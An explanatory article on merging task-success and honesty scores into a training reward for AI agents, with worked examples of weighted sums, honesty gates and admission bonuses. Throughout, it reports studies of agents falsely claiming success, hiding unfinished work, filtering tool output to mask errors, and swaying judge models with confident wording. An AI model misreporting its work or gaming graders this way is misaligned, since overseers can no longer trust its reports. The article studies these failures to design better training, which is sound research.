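# Combining honesty and task-success scores into one training signal

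## What is scored, and why does training need a single number?

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it take actions, such as reading files, running commands or querying a booking system. It uses the result of each action to choose the next one. When it stops, it normally writes a report of what it did and whether the task succeeded. People who give agents long tasks rarely follow every step, so the report is often all they read before accepting the work. Developers who train agents can grade both the work and the report, but they then need a rule for combining the two grades into one training signal. That rule determines whether an agent that has failed scores higher by admitting it or by claiming success.

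Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. The transcript is the complete record of a run, including every tool call and result. The outcome is the state of the environment afterwards. A flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The task score, T, grades the work itself. The honesty score, H, grades how accurately the report describes the work. Both run from 0 to 1. If a task can only succeed or fail, and the agent can only report one or the other, there are four cases:

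| | Agent reports success | Agent reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Task succeeded** | Accurate claim: T and H should both be high | Mistaken admission: T should be high, H low |
| **Task failed** | False success claim: T and H should both be low | Candid admission: T should be low, H high |

Mistaken admissions seem to be rare. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the record of their work. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, and all nine unsupported reports claimed completion. The difficulty for training is in the bottom row, where the work has failed but the agent can still choose how to report it.

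### Who produces the two scores

T can come from code, a human rater or a judge model (a second language model that follows a rubric). Tests run by code are inexpensive to run and hard to influence, but they only work when a program can check the end state. A person or a judge model has to read a market scan or a design document, and the agent's own description of the work may influence the grade.

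Scoring H requires different evidence. The grader must compare the report with the transcript and the outcome, looking for statements that the record contradicts or fails to support. A human or a judge model with access to the transcript can do this. A short program can check some statements, such as whether the agent opened a file, against the tool log.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, recommend scoring the report separately from the task. Two of their cases show why. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to a different branch from the one the user's pull request tracked, so it had not delivered the changes as requested. A grader that counts passing tests could still give it a high T. Another agent did real work, creating four to-do files, but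 reported that the number of pending items had gone from 6 to 14, when the true count was 10. With one overall grade, a middling mark could mean either poor work or a poor report, and a rater could credit an honest report of a failed task only by inflating the grade for the task.

H also has a weakness, because a grader that only deducts for false statements favours agents that leave things out. This is partly why Yang and colleagues also propose comparing matched reports of the same work.

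### How training uses scores

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an attempt, a grader gives it a number (the reward), and the algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward attempts become more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples a group of attempts at the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments, and compares each attempt's reward with the group average. The difference, after rescaling, is the attempt's credit, which can be positive or negative. In the basic form, every token (word or word fragment) in an attempt receives the same credit, so a sentence claiming success gets the same credit as the code above it. Because attempts are compared only within their group, the model can still learn from a task that every attempt fails, as long as the scores differ. It then learns from whatever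 separates the scores, including the wording of the report.

Preference training starts from comparisons. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a rater looks at two responses to one prompt and marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. A reward model then learns to give each response a single score r, fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring response 1 to response 2 is

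$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Only the difference between the scores matters. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Direct alignment algorithms, the best known being Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train directly on the chosen and rejected responses.

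### Why the scores have to merge

Suppose one attempt has a task-success score T of 0.5 and a false report, and another has a T of 0.2 and an accurate report. The first attempt scores higher on T, but the second scores higher on the honesty score H. A training update cannot make each attempt more likely than the other. A rater labeling a preference pair faces the same conflict, because they can choose only one response.

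Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report in *GDPO* that people training with several rewards usually add them up, often after weighting each one, and apply GRPO to the total. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the same arrangement, with weights supplied by the user. Someone therefore has to decide how much a point of honesty is worth in points of task success. A plain sum treats them as equal. A rater who records only an overall preference also weighs honesty against task success, but does not record the weights.

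Three rules for the merger are:

- **Weighted sum:** train on T + wH, where w is the honesty weight.
- **Honesty gate:** count T only when the report passes the honesty check.
- **Lexicographic priority:** compare honesty first, and use task success only to break ties.

Liu and colleagues describe the first two in general terms. Their gate sets one reward to zero unless another reaches a chosen threshold. In Anthropic's guide, evaluators can similarly choose between a weighted total and a requirement that every grader pass. Lexicographic priority is named after dictionary order, in which the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters match.

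### How often agents overstate success

The choice of rule would matter little if agents seldom misreported their work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built a test called OverclaimBench from five file-review jobs, including a security audit of a billing service and the vetting of 240 mathematical proofs. They ran twelve models, normally 20 times per job. Eight of the models were proprietary and ran in their makers' own command-line programs. Nothing obstructed the work, and every job fit within the models' context windows. The researchers then used the tool calls to establish which files had reached the agent, leniently counting a file if the agent had received even one line found in no other file.

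Even so, the agent missed at least one file entirely in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs it explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. Smyth and colleagues call both groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of incomplete runs, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. The explicit claims are closer to a false success claim, since silence about a gap is a different fault and harder to check. These rates come from long, tedious reviews, which the team made demanding partly because simpler ones did not reliably bring out the behaviour.

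Yang and colleagues checked 435 work reports from SWE-chat, a collection of logged conversations between developers and coding agents in public software repositories, against the records that preceded them. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%) and three or more in 57. These counts include every kind of error, such as wrong totals. To find out which kinds are common, the team examined a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Of these, 69.3% overstated task success. The share among all unfaithful claims may be lower, because users probably notice a fix that doesn't work more readily than a miscounted list.

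The headline rates differ mainly because they use different denominators. Smyth and colleagues' 52.8% is a share of incomplete runs, while Yang and colleagues' 37.24% is a share of all the reports they checked, whether or not the task had succeeded. Explicit overclaims occur in 35.9% of all OverclaimBench runs.

The frequency of false success also varies with the setting. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) sorted 1,730 failed customer-service runs by their closing messages. False success accounted for nearly half the failures on airline and retail tasks but only 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Telecom was the only domain with such a check, so something else about it could explain the difference.

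It is less clear how much of this comes from training. Smyth and colleagues suspect that graders give a lower score to a report that admits the work is partial than to one that claims it is complete, in which case training penalises the admission. They did not test this. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been easy enough that agents always did the work they reported, so training never rewarded honest reports over false ones. If so, no formula for combining T and H will help until the training tasks include some that agents fail to complete.

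### A running example

A coding agent has tried to repair a program and failed. A judge model grades the work, and an honesty checker either passes the agent's report (H = 1) or flags it (H = 0).

| After the failed repair | False success claim | Candid admission |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score T | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of reports flagged as dishonest | 70% | 10% |
| Average honesty score H | 0.3 | 0.9 |

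The claim gain, G, is the average task score on failed tasks after a false claim of success, minus the average after an admission of failure. Here it is 0.3. The catch rate, d, is the share of false success claims that the checker marks as dishonest, here 0.7. The false alarm rate, f, is the share of honest reports that the checker marks as dishonest, here 0.1.

If T came from tests alone, the report could not change it and G would be zero. With judge models, a G of 0.3 is realistic. Advani had language models judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks, and three judges rated runs with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, whether or not the task was completed. In random pairs of failed runs, where one claimed success and the other admitted failure, the judges scored the false claim higher roughly 70% to 82% of the time.

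However, the work also differed between those runs, so the gap does not isolate G. In OverclaimBench, agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 58.2% for agents that falsely claimed a full one. This was partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the defects were harder to spot. A grader that gives admissions lower scores may therefore sometimes be responding to worse work. In the running example, the failed repairs are equally bad and only the report differs.

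The checker's figures are also within the range of current tools. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on the model GPT-6 Astra, caught 86.98% of unfaithful claims and flagged 2.24% of faithful ones. Given only a one-line request to look for unfaithful claims, the same model caught 59.71% and flagged 4.17%. These rates are per claim, and a report usually contains several. If the errors were independent, FaithDetector would raise at least one false alarm in about 13% of honest reports with six claims, which is about the average number in that test. Some checkers are weaker. Advani's strongest language-model judge caught 13% of false successes when set to flag one run in ten.

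Suppose GRPO samples four attempts at the repair and all four fail. Two agents claim success and two admit failure. When T is the only reward, the group average is 0.35. Each false claim scores 0.15 above the average and each admission 0.15 below, so the update makes false claims more likely, even though no attempt did better work than any other.

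## How large must the honesty weight be in a weighted sum?

When tests alone decide the task score, G is zero, and the scores for different reports of a failed repair differ only in the honesty term wH. In the running example, a false claim then earns 0.3w on average and an admission earns 0.9w. The admission scores 0.6w higher, so any weight above zero favours it.

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) describes the opposite extreme. It models an agent that receives a bonus for a successful outcome. The agent's claim has to match the outcome if someone verifies it, but otherwise any positive bonus makes it optimal to claim success whatever happened. Judge models and human raters fall between these extremes because they look at some of the work and also read the agent's account of it. The honesty weight must be larger the more that account can raise their grade.

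### Do claims of success raise the task score?

The runs that Advani's judges scored differed in both work and wording. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) provides a cleaner test by changing only the wording. The researchers took 800 recorded runs of web-browsing agents, kept every action and screenshot, rewrote the reasoning the agent had written at each step, and asked nine judge models whether each run had succeeded.

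The share of failed runs judged successful rose 20 to 30 percentage points on two of the judges, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, when rewrites invented progress, and 5 to 10 points when they only sounded more confident. Invented progress had less effect on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, adding about 7.5 points, and a warning not to trust the agent's reasoning cut that to 3. The same warning only reduced the increase on GPT-4o from 27 points to 18.

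When a judge can only pass or fail a run, the average T on failed tasks is the share of them that it passes. A rise of 20 to 30 percentage points is therefore a rise of 0.2 to 0.3 in average T, about the size of G in the running example. The match isn't exact, because the rewrites changed the agent's intermediate reasoning rather than its closing report, and they were compared with its original reasoning rather than with an admission of failure. An explicit admission would probably have scored lower than the original reasoning.

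Advani ran a preliminary test closer to the case of the closing report. Rewriting the closing messages of honest failures in a confident style changed roughly 20% to 25% of verdicts.

A judge with tools can still be misled by a false claim. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that could run code, query databases and inspect files, adding one false sentence to their prompts. The sentence said that a domain expert had reviewed the run and was confident of the wrong verdict. Across four judges and five datasets, it reversed up to 40% of the verdicts that the judges got right without it. For the two Claude judges, 67% to 75% of these reversals came after the judge had investigated and reached the correct conclusion. Claims worded with "definitely" swayed the judges more than claims worded with "might".

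An agent's report carries less authority than an expert's note. The effect was roughly half as large when Brown and colleagues placed the sentence among the agent's messages partway through the run. They also found that false notes of failure overturned more verdicts than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. If agents' reports work the same way, part of G comes from agents losing marks for admitting failure, and a developer who only looks for inflated scores will underestimate G.

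The best evidence for a small G comes from *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), which randomised whether judge models saw a coding agent's final message alongside its code change. Adding the message moved the judges' acceptance rate for failed code changes by between −1.5 and +0.6 percentage points. Without the message, the judges were far from accurate, with a typical acceptance rate for failed changes of 40% for the strictest judge and about 66% for the other two. But an error that raises T equally after a claim and after an admission cancels out of G. Li did not vary the message's content, so the test could have missed a difference between claims and admissions. Still, G may well be smaller when the judge sees a short, complete piece of work than when it has to follow a long series of browser steps.

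Evidence on human raters is thinner. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and tried to distinguish genuine compliance with instructions from false compliance using only the text. Their agreement was a little better than chance (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The majority did not recognise any of the 15 genuinely compliant responses, so the raters were not simply believing what they read. The study shows that the text gave them little help in telling the two apart, but it doesn't measure how much a claim raises a grade. Li cites more direct evidence from Wen and colleagues (2025), who found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept the trained model's wrong outputs.

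Training can also push G above its starting value. Yang and colleagues cite *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), in which a model trained to imitate the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success to that output. Its judge scores rose, but its accuracy did not.

### The break-even weight

Let $T_c$ be the average task score after a false success claim and $T_a$ the average after a candid admission, both on failed tasks. The honesty checker passes a false claim with probability 1 − d and an admission with probability 1 − f. The average rewards are then

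$$\text{false claim: } T_c + w(1-d) \qquad\qquad \text{admission: } T_a + w(1-f)$$

Subtracting one from the other, the admission earns more when w(d − f) is greater than $T_c - T_a$, which is G. If d is greater than f, that means

$$w > \frac{G}{d-f}$$

The right-hand side is the break-even weight, which in the running example is 0.3 / (0.7 − 0.1) = 0.5. At w = 0.3, the false claim scores higher, with 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.59 against 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.47 for the admission. At w = 1, the admission scores higher, with 1.1 against 0.8.

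If the checker catches only 30% of false claims, the break-even weight rises to 0.3 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 1.5. A plain sum, with w = 1, would then score the false claim 1.2 and the admission 1.1, slightly favoring the false claim on every failed task. The table shows how quickly the required weight grows as the catch rate approaches the false alarm rate, here fixed at 10%.

| Catch rate d | Break-even weight if G = 0.1 | Break-even weight if G = 0.3 |
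|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 70% | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 20% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 10% | none | none |

A developer who has measured the checker's d and f but not G can cautiously set the weight above 1/(d − f). This is enough because T runs from 0 to 1, so G cannot exceed 1. With d = 0.7 and f = 0.1, the bound is about 1.67.

The formula should use the checker's false alarm rate on candid admissions of failure, which may differ from its rate on all honest reports. Most honest reports describe successful work, so a checker that tends to flag any mention of failure could have a low false alarm rate overall and a high one on admissions.

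Long reports also raise the break-even weight. If G were 0.3 and FaithDetector checked a one-claim report, the break-even weight would be 0.3 / (0.87 − 0.02), or 0.35. Now suppose that reports have six claims and that a single flag counts against the whole report. If the errors are independent, FaithDetector flags a report with one false claim about 88% of the time and a fully honest one about 13% of the time. The difference between the two rates falls from 0.85 to 0.76, and the break-even weight rises to 0.40. With the weaker, one-line prompt that Yang and colleagues used for comparison, the break-even weight rises from 0.54 to 0.67.

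These rates can also drift as the agent improves. Among 35 coding agents, Li found that the stronger the agent, the worse judges were at separating its successes from its failures. On comparable tasks, judges accepted failed work from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than from the weaker half. Li studied judges of code, not checkers of reports, and compared different agents instead of following one through training. But if the catch rate in the running example fell by 25 points, from 70% to 45%, the break-even weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.86, and a weight of 0.6 that was adequate at the start would become too small.

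### Why an average catch rate is not enough

The formula uses one catch rate for all failed repairs. Suppose instead that failed repairs come in two equally common kinds. In one kind, the agent ran the tests and the log shows a failure, so the checker catches 95% of false claims. In the other, the agent never ran the tests, and the checker catches 45%. The average is still 70%, and a developer who sets w = 0.6 is above the average break-even of 0.5.

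With that weight, admitting failure earns 0.74 in either case. A false claim of success earns 0.53 when the log shows a failure and 0.83 when no tests ran. An agent that always claims success therefore averages 0.68, less than the 0.74 from always admitting failure. Training favours a mixed policy of admitting failure when the log shows a failure and claiming success when no tests ran, because it averages about 0.79.

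The condition therefore has to hold in every situation s that the agent can tell apart:

$$w > \frac{G_s}{d_s - f_s} \quad \text{for every such } s$$

In this example the weight must exceed 0.86, the break-even when no tests ran. G can vary between situations as well. Where evidence is scarce, the judge may lean more heavily on the report while the checker has less to check it against, which raises G and lowers d together. (Such shared errors also affect the honesty gate.)

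Situations that the agent cannot tell apart do not need separate conditions, because the agent has to treat them alike and only their average affects its choice. Random errors in a checker therefore do less damage than predictable ones. A checker that misses a random 30% of false claims has the same catch rate everywhere, so a single weight can make up for the misses.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, make the same distinction in a more general setting. Eliciting latent knowledge means training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about facts its evaluators cannot observe. In their model, an evaluator rewards an answer when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. The agent may still do best by being honest if the evaluator's mistakes are unpredictable noise, but if they follow a pattern, the agent can learn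 and exploit it.

They prove a strong version of this for "robustly capable" agents, which find the highest-scoring policy however their environment changes. When the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent is dishonest. It becomes what they call an evaluation simulator, giving the answer the evaluator will think is true even when its own best guess is different. The theorem concerns idealised agents making a single decision, and a real training run may stop well short of the best policy, but the theorem does show which way the reward pushes.

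In the failed repair example, no weight can fix the ranking if the honesty checker wrongly classifies the repair as working. The checker then passes the false claim of success and flags the admission of failure for contradicting its classification, so the catch rate d is zero and the false alarm rate f is 100%. At w = 1, the false claim scores 1.5 and the admission 0.2. Doubling the weight widens the gap from 1.3 to 2.3. If d and f were equal instead, the honesty scores would cancel and the false claim would keep its lead of G at every weight.

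A poorly chosen checker could have this problem on most failed tasks. Advani's judges usually scored admissions of failure below false claims of success, so a developer who treated a low completion score as a sign of dishonesty would flag admissions more often than false claims.

Predictable blind spots also occur in ordinary evaluation. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, judge models of the GPT-4.1 tier passed 9 to 11 of the 11 runs in which people had confirmed that the agent committed to an action prematurely. Those judges graded runs rather than reports, and 11 cases is a small sample. An honesty checker with a comparable gap could still have a good average catch rate if such failures were rare early in training, but they might become more common once the agent learned that they increased its reward.

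An agent's own actions can also leave a checker without the evidence it needs. In one of the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied, a coding agent filtered a code-checking tool's output down to a line showing 236 files checked and no fixes applied, then reported "All clean." The tool prints the same line when it has found errors, and a later check did find one, but nothing in the filtered output contradicted the report. A checker can flag unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, but this can produce more false alarms. For example, FaithDetector flagged a correct statement that an installation command had created a particular file, because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

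Training experiments also show that the pattern of a monitor's errors matters, as well as their number. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that simulated monitors with random errors suppressed cheating at least as well as realistic monitors of similar or higher accuracy.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that training may still produce an evaluation simulator if the evaluator is always right in training but errs on some later tasks. In training, the simulator and an honest agent give the same answers and earn the same reward. The honesty weight multiplies both honesty scores equally, so changing it cannot make training favor the honest agent.

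### What a large weight does to effort

Because a low weight can reward false claims, a designer might choose a very high one. In the simplest case, this does not make the agent stop trying, even though it can earn the honesty score by failing and admitting it. Suppose a successful repair scores T = 1, a failed one scores T = 0.2, and honest reports of either outcome get an average honesty score of 0.9. With an honesty weight of w, an honest success then scores 1 + 0.9w and an honest failure scores 0.2 + 0.9w, so the difference is 0.8 at any weight.

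A higher honesty weight can strengthen the incentive to do the work, because it makes bluffing less rewarding by comparison. The last column of the table compares the score for an honest success with that of the highest-scoring report after a failure.

| Weight w | Honest success | False success claim | Candid admission | Reward for succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
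| 0.3 | 1.27 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

With no honesty term, an agent that fails can still get half a point by claiming success, so succeeding earns only 0.5 more than bluffing. Raising the weight to break-even increases this advantage to 0.8. Raising it further doesn't strengthen the incentive to succeed, because the agent's best response to failure is already to admit it.

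If ambitious work is harder to report accurately, a larger honesty weight reduces the reward for succeeding. A repair that touches many parts of a program needs a longer report, and each additional statement is another chance for an error or a false alarm. At FaithDetector's false alarm rate, and assuming errors are independent, an entirely accurate report would pass 96% of the time with two claims and 76% of the time with twelve. If successes need twelve claims and admissions only two, the reward for succeeding falls from 0.8 to about 0.8 − 0.19w. It is 0.61 at w = 1 and reaches zero at a weight of about 4.

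A much lower weight can reverse the ranking of two honest attempts. Suppose an ambitious repair earns an average T only 0.1 higher than a cautious one, and the ambitious repair needs twelve claims while the cautious one needs two. The ambitious repair then earns a higher total only if w is below 0.1 / 0.19, or about 0.52, which is barely above the break-even weight of 0.5 in the running example. With a somewhat weaker honesty checker, no weight would both discourage false claims and keep the ambitious repair worthwhile.

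This penalty comes partly from making H a single verdict on the whole report. If H were instead the share of claims that pass, an accurate report with twelve claims would score the same on average as one with two. But one false claim of success among eleven accurate details would then lower the honesty score by only about a twelfth, so the break-even weight for that false claim would be much higher. Giving more weight to the claim about the outcome than to the minor details would ease this conflict.

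### Vague reports and omissions

A failed agent can also write a report that neither claims success nor admits failure. For example, "I updated the initialization routine and added error handling" may be true even if the repair does not work. If the checker deducts only for false statements, this report gets the same honesty score as an admission of failure, but it avoids the drop in T that an admission causes.

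Suppose the judge gives the vague report a task score of 0.4, between the 0.5 for a false claim and the 0.2 for an admission, and the checker flags it as rarely as it flags honest reports. The vague report's total is then 0.4 + 0.9w, which is 0.2 higher than the admission's at every weight and higher than the false claim's once w passes about 0.17. Raising the weight in this example discourages false claims, but it leads the agent to write vague reports instead of admissions, so a developer who tracked only the number of false claims would see a steady improvement.

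Such omissions are already common. In more than a quarter of the incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench, the agent did not report the gap. To count these omissions, Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the files that had and had not reached the agent, along with the agent's final reply and any saved report. A grader who has only the report, or who only checks its statements one at a time, cannot notice what is missing.

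The honesty weight discourages omissions only if the honesty score penalizes undisclosed failures. If the checker in the example flagged half of the vague reports, they would earn 0.4 + 0.5w on average, and the admission would earn more once w exceeded 0.5. The break-even formula still applies, with G replaced by the vague report's gain in T and d by the rate at which the checker flags vague reports.

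The opposite fault is to withdraw or qualify so much that the report hides real progress. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places when one of them, a chart button, had only the supporting code. Dropping the whole claim would remove the error, but the report would no longer show where the work was complete. They propose testing a scoring method on three reports of the same work: one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too heavily. All three should get the same task score, and the faithful report should get the highest honesty score.

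## What changes if the task score counts only when the report is honest?

Under a weighted sum, an agent keeps its task score even when the honesty checker catches it lying. An honesty gate takes that score away. With an honesty score H of either 0 or 1, the agent trains on

$$\text{reward} = T \times H$$

Under this rule, a report flagged as dishonest gets no reward, and an accepted report gets its full task score. The developer doesn't have to choose a weight between honesty and task success, which is part of the rule's appeal. But the rule also removes the separate honesty term, which rewarded an agent for admitting a failure.

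### What a failed agent earns

Suppose the task grade is also pass or fail. In the running example, the judge model then passes 50% of failed repairs when the agent claims success and 20% when it admits failure. The honesty checker accepts 30% of the false claims and 90% of the admissions. If the judge and the checker err independently, a false claim earns 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average and an admission earns 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The admission therefore earns slightly more under the gate, whereas under a weighted sum it would earn more only if the honesty weight were above 0.5.

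However, this lead depends on the judge's mistakes. An admitted failure gets a task score above zero only when the judge passes a repair that the agent has just described as broken. A better judge would give every admitted failure 0, but a false claim would still get a full point whenever it got past both graders. A better honesty checker would make this rarer, but even if it caught 99% of false claims, they would still average slightly more than admissions.

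Suppose GRPO samples four failed attempts, two with false claims and two with admissions, and both graders accept one of the false claims. That attempt earns 1 and the other three earn 0, so the group average is 0.25. The successful lie scores 0.75 above the average. The two admissions and the lie that the checker caught each score 0.25 below it, so the update discourages all three equally.

If the task score T depends only on tests, a failed repair scores 0 however the agent reports it. Unlike a weighted sum, counting T only when the report is honest then gives a false claim of success and an admission of failure the same reward, so it doesn't push the agent towards either.

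The gate also favours vague reports over admissions of failure. Suppose, as before, that the judge gives a vague report of a failed repair 0.4 on average and the checker accepts it 90% of the time. The vague report then earns 0.36 on average, twice as much as an admission. Even if the checker flagged half of all vague reports, they would earn 0.20 on average, still slightly more than an admission.

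### When both graders make the same mistakes

In a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the judge and the checker are fooled by the same reports. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a false claim earns 0.5 + 0.3w either way. The average of a product also depends on how the two scores vary together:

$$\text{average of } T \times H = (\text{average } T)(\text{average } H) + \text{covariance of } T \text{ and } H$$

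The table shows two ways the same graders could treat 100 false claims. In both, the judge passes 50 and the checker accepts 30.

| Of 100 false claims | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Fool both graders | 15 | 30 |
| Fool only the judge | 35 | 20 |
| Fool only the honesty checker | 15 | 0 |
| Fool neither | 35 | 50 |
| **Average reward under the gate** | **0.15** | **0.30** |

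If the judge passes every lie that the honesty checker accepts, the false claim earns 0.30 and the admission earns 0.18. The false claim earns more whenever the judge passes over 60% of those lies, and that share is already 50% when the judge's errors are independent of the checker's.

Shared errors can also lower the admission's score. If both graders mistake a broken repair for a working one, the judge passes the repair but the checker flags the admission, which then loses the task score it would have received. If all the checker's false alarms fall in those cases, the admission's average drops from 0.18 to 0.10.

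The honesty and task graders are likely to make some of the same mistakes when they read the same transcript, and more so if one model does both jobs. For example, filtered tool output can hide a failure from both. A developer can reduce this overlap by giving the graders different evidence, such as by scoring the task with tests that the agent never sees.

### Paying for admissions or fining dishonest reports

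A developer can fix the gate by adding a fixed reward, c, for each admission that the checker accepts as honest. In the difficult case, where errors are fully shared and every admitted failure has a task score of 0, a false claim earns 0.30 and an admission earns 0.9c. The admission therefore earns more when c is above 1/3.

Alternatively, the developer can subtract a penalty, F, from the score of every report that the checker judges dishonest. A false claim then earns 0.3 − 0.7F and an admission earns −0.1F, so the admission earns more when F is above 0.5.

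The two repairs depend on the checker in different ways. The table keeps the false alarm rate at 10% and again assumes that the judge passes half of all false claims, with errors that overlap as much as possible.

| Catch rate d | False claim earns | Minimum payment c | Minimum fine F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| 70% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 2.50 |
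| 10% | 0.50 | 0.56 | none |

A penalty for flagged reports acts like an honesty weight added to the gate, so it works only if the checker flags false claims more often than admissions of failure. A bonus for admitting failure can work even if the checker cannot tell the two apart, because a grader can see from the report itself whether it admits failure. The bonus also handles vague reports better. In the example with independent errors, the vague report received a reward of 0.36, so a bonus above 0.4 would make admitting failure the better choice. A penalty would lower both rewards equally, because the checker flags vague reports no more often than honest ones.

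Neither remedy works if both graders rate a broken program as certainly correct, and a larger honesty weight doesn't help either. The agent never receives the bonus, and only honest reports receive the penalty.

### How large can the payment be?

If the payment is too generous, the agent may do better by giving up. Suppose a serious attempt has a 30% chance of success and an effort cost of 0.1, which might come from a penalty on long runs. True claims of success earn 0.9 on average, because the checker wrongly flags one in ten. An agent that tries, and admits failure when it fails, earns

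$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.9c - 0.1 = 0.17 + 0.63c$$

An agent that gives up immediately and admits failure earns 0.9c. Trying is better only if 0.17 is greater than 0.27c, so c must stay below about 0.63. With the lower limit of 1/3, this leaves a fairly wide range for c.

The range of workable rewards depends on how hard the task is. The upper limit is 0.78 with a 50% chance of success and 0.44 with a 20% chance. Below a chance of about 17%, the upper limit falls under 1/3, so no reward can both prevent false claims and keep the agent trying. But even without the reward, an agent that can get 0.30 by bluffing without doing the work has no reason to attempt such a task.

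A fine has no comparable upper limit. The agent faces the same 10% chance of a false alarm whether it tries or gives up, so in this example trying earns 0.17 more at any fine. But a large fine penalises long, accurate reports, as a large honesty weight does, and it can give the agent a reason not to report. With a fine of 0.6, an admission earns −0.06 on average, so an agent that could end the run without a report and score 0 would do so.

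Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, used a reward that combines a gate, partial payments and fines. Their agents write programs with proofs that a verifier can check. An agent can cheat by weakening the specification that the program must meet, or by telling the verifier to assume what it was supposed to prove. An audit looks for both, and the scores are:

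| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Proof that works only because the specification changed | −1 to 0 |
| Proof that assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |
| Nothing submitted | −1.5 |

An honest partial proof therefore always scores at least as high as a complete one obtained by cheating, and staying silent scores lower than any honest attempt.

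The team compared this graded reward with one that gave 1 for a sound, complete proof and 0 for everything else, which is close to a plain gate. On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of verified programs, a 35-billion-parameter model produced verified code 93.5% of the time when trained on the graded reward and 71.0% when trained on the all-or-nothing reward. When the model only had to write the proof annotations, the rates were 76.7% and 75.2%. Ma and colleagues attribute the larger gap to groups in which every attempt failed, where the all-or-nothing reward gave the model nothing to learn from. However, their partial credit rewarded progress on the proof and the audit examined the work itself, so neither scored the agent's account of what it had done.

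### A precedent in the economics of law enforcement

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) studies when people will confess to breaking a rule. In its model, an authority examines people at random and fines any who broke the rule. Someone who faces a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine expects to lose $100 by keeping quiet. If the authority charges $100 or slightly less for a confession, that person will confess, and breaking the rule becomes essentially no more attractive than before.

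Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the survey *law, public enforcement of*, also point out that the reward for confessing can be so small that deterrence barely falls. The equivalent for an agent is a reward for admissions just above the minimum. At c = 1/3, an admission scores 0.30, the same as the false claim it replaces. An honest success still scores 0.60 more than a failure, so the agent has as much reason to do the work as before.

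In Kaplow and Shavell's economic model, an examination clears a guilty person with probability $q_0$ and convicts an innocent one with probability $q_1$. The deterrent is then proportional to $1 - q_0 - q_1$. For an honesty checker, this is the catch rate minus the false alarm rate, the same difference that determines the minimum fine.

Their authority saves money by not examining people who confess. A developer could also reward every explicit admission without checking it. That would remove false alarms on admissions and lower the minimum reward from 1/3 to 0.30. The risk seems small for the claim of failure itself, since agents seldom report failure after succeeding, but an unchecked admission could still include false statements about what the agent tried.

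When the economists allowed for several offences of different severity, the best scheme most often examined people who reported no offence and never examined those who confessed to the worst offences. This suggests directing most honesty checks at reports of complete success.

The comparison is limited because people in the model choose whether to break the rule, while an agent can fail after a serious attempt. The economic result supports rewarding admissions at a level that preserves the incentive to succeed, but it doesn't show that a training algorithm will find the honest policy.

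### Which score should control the other?

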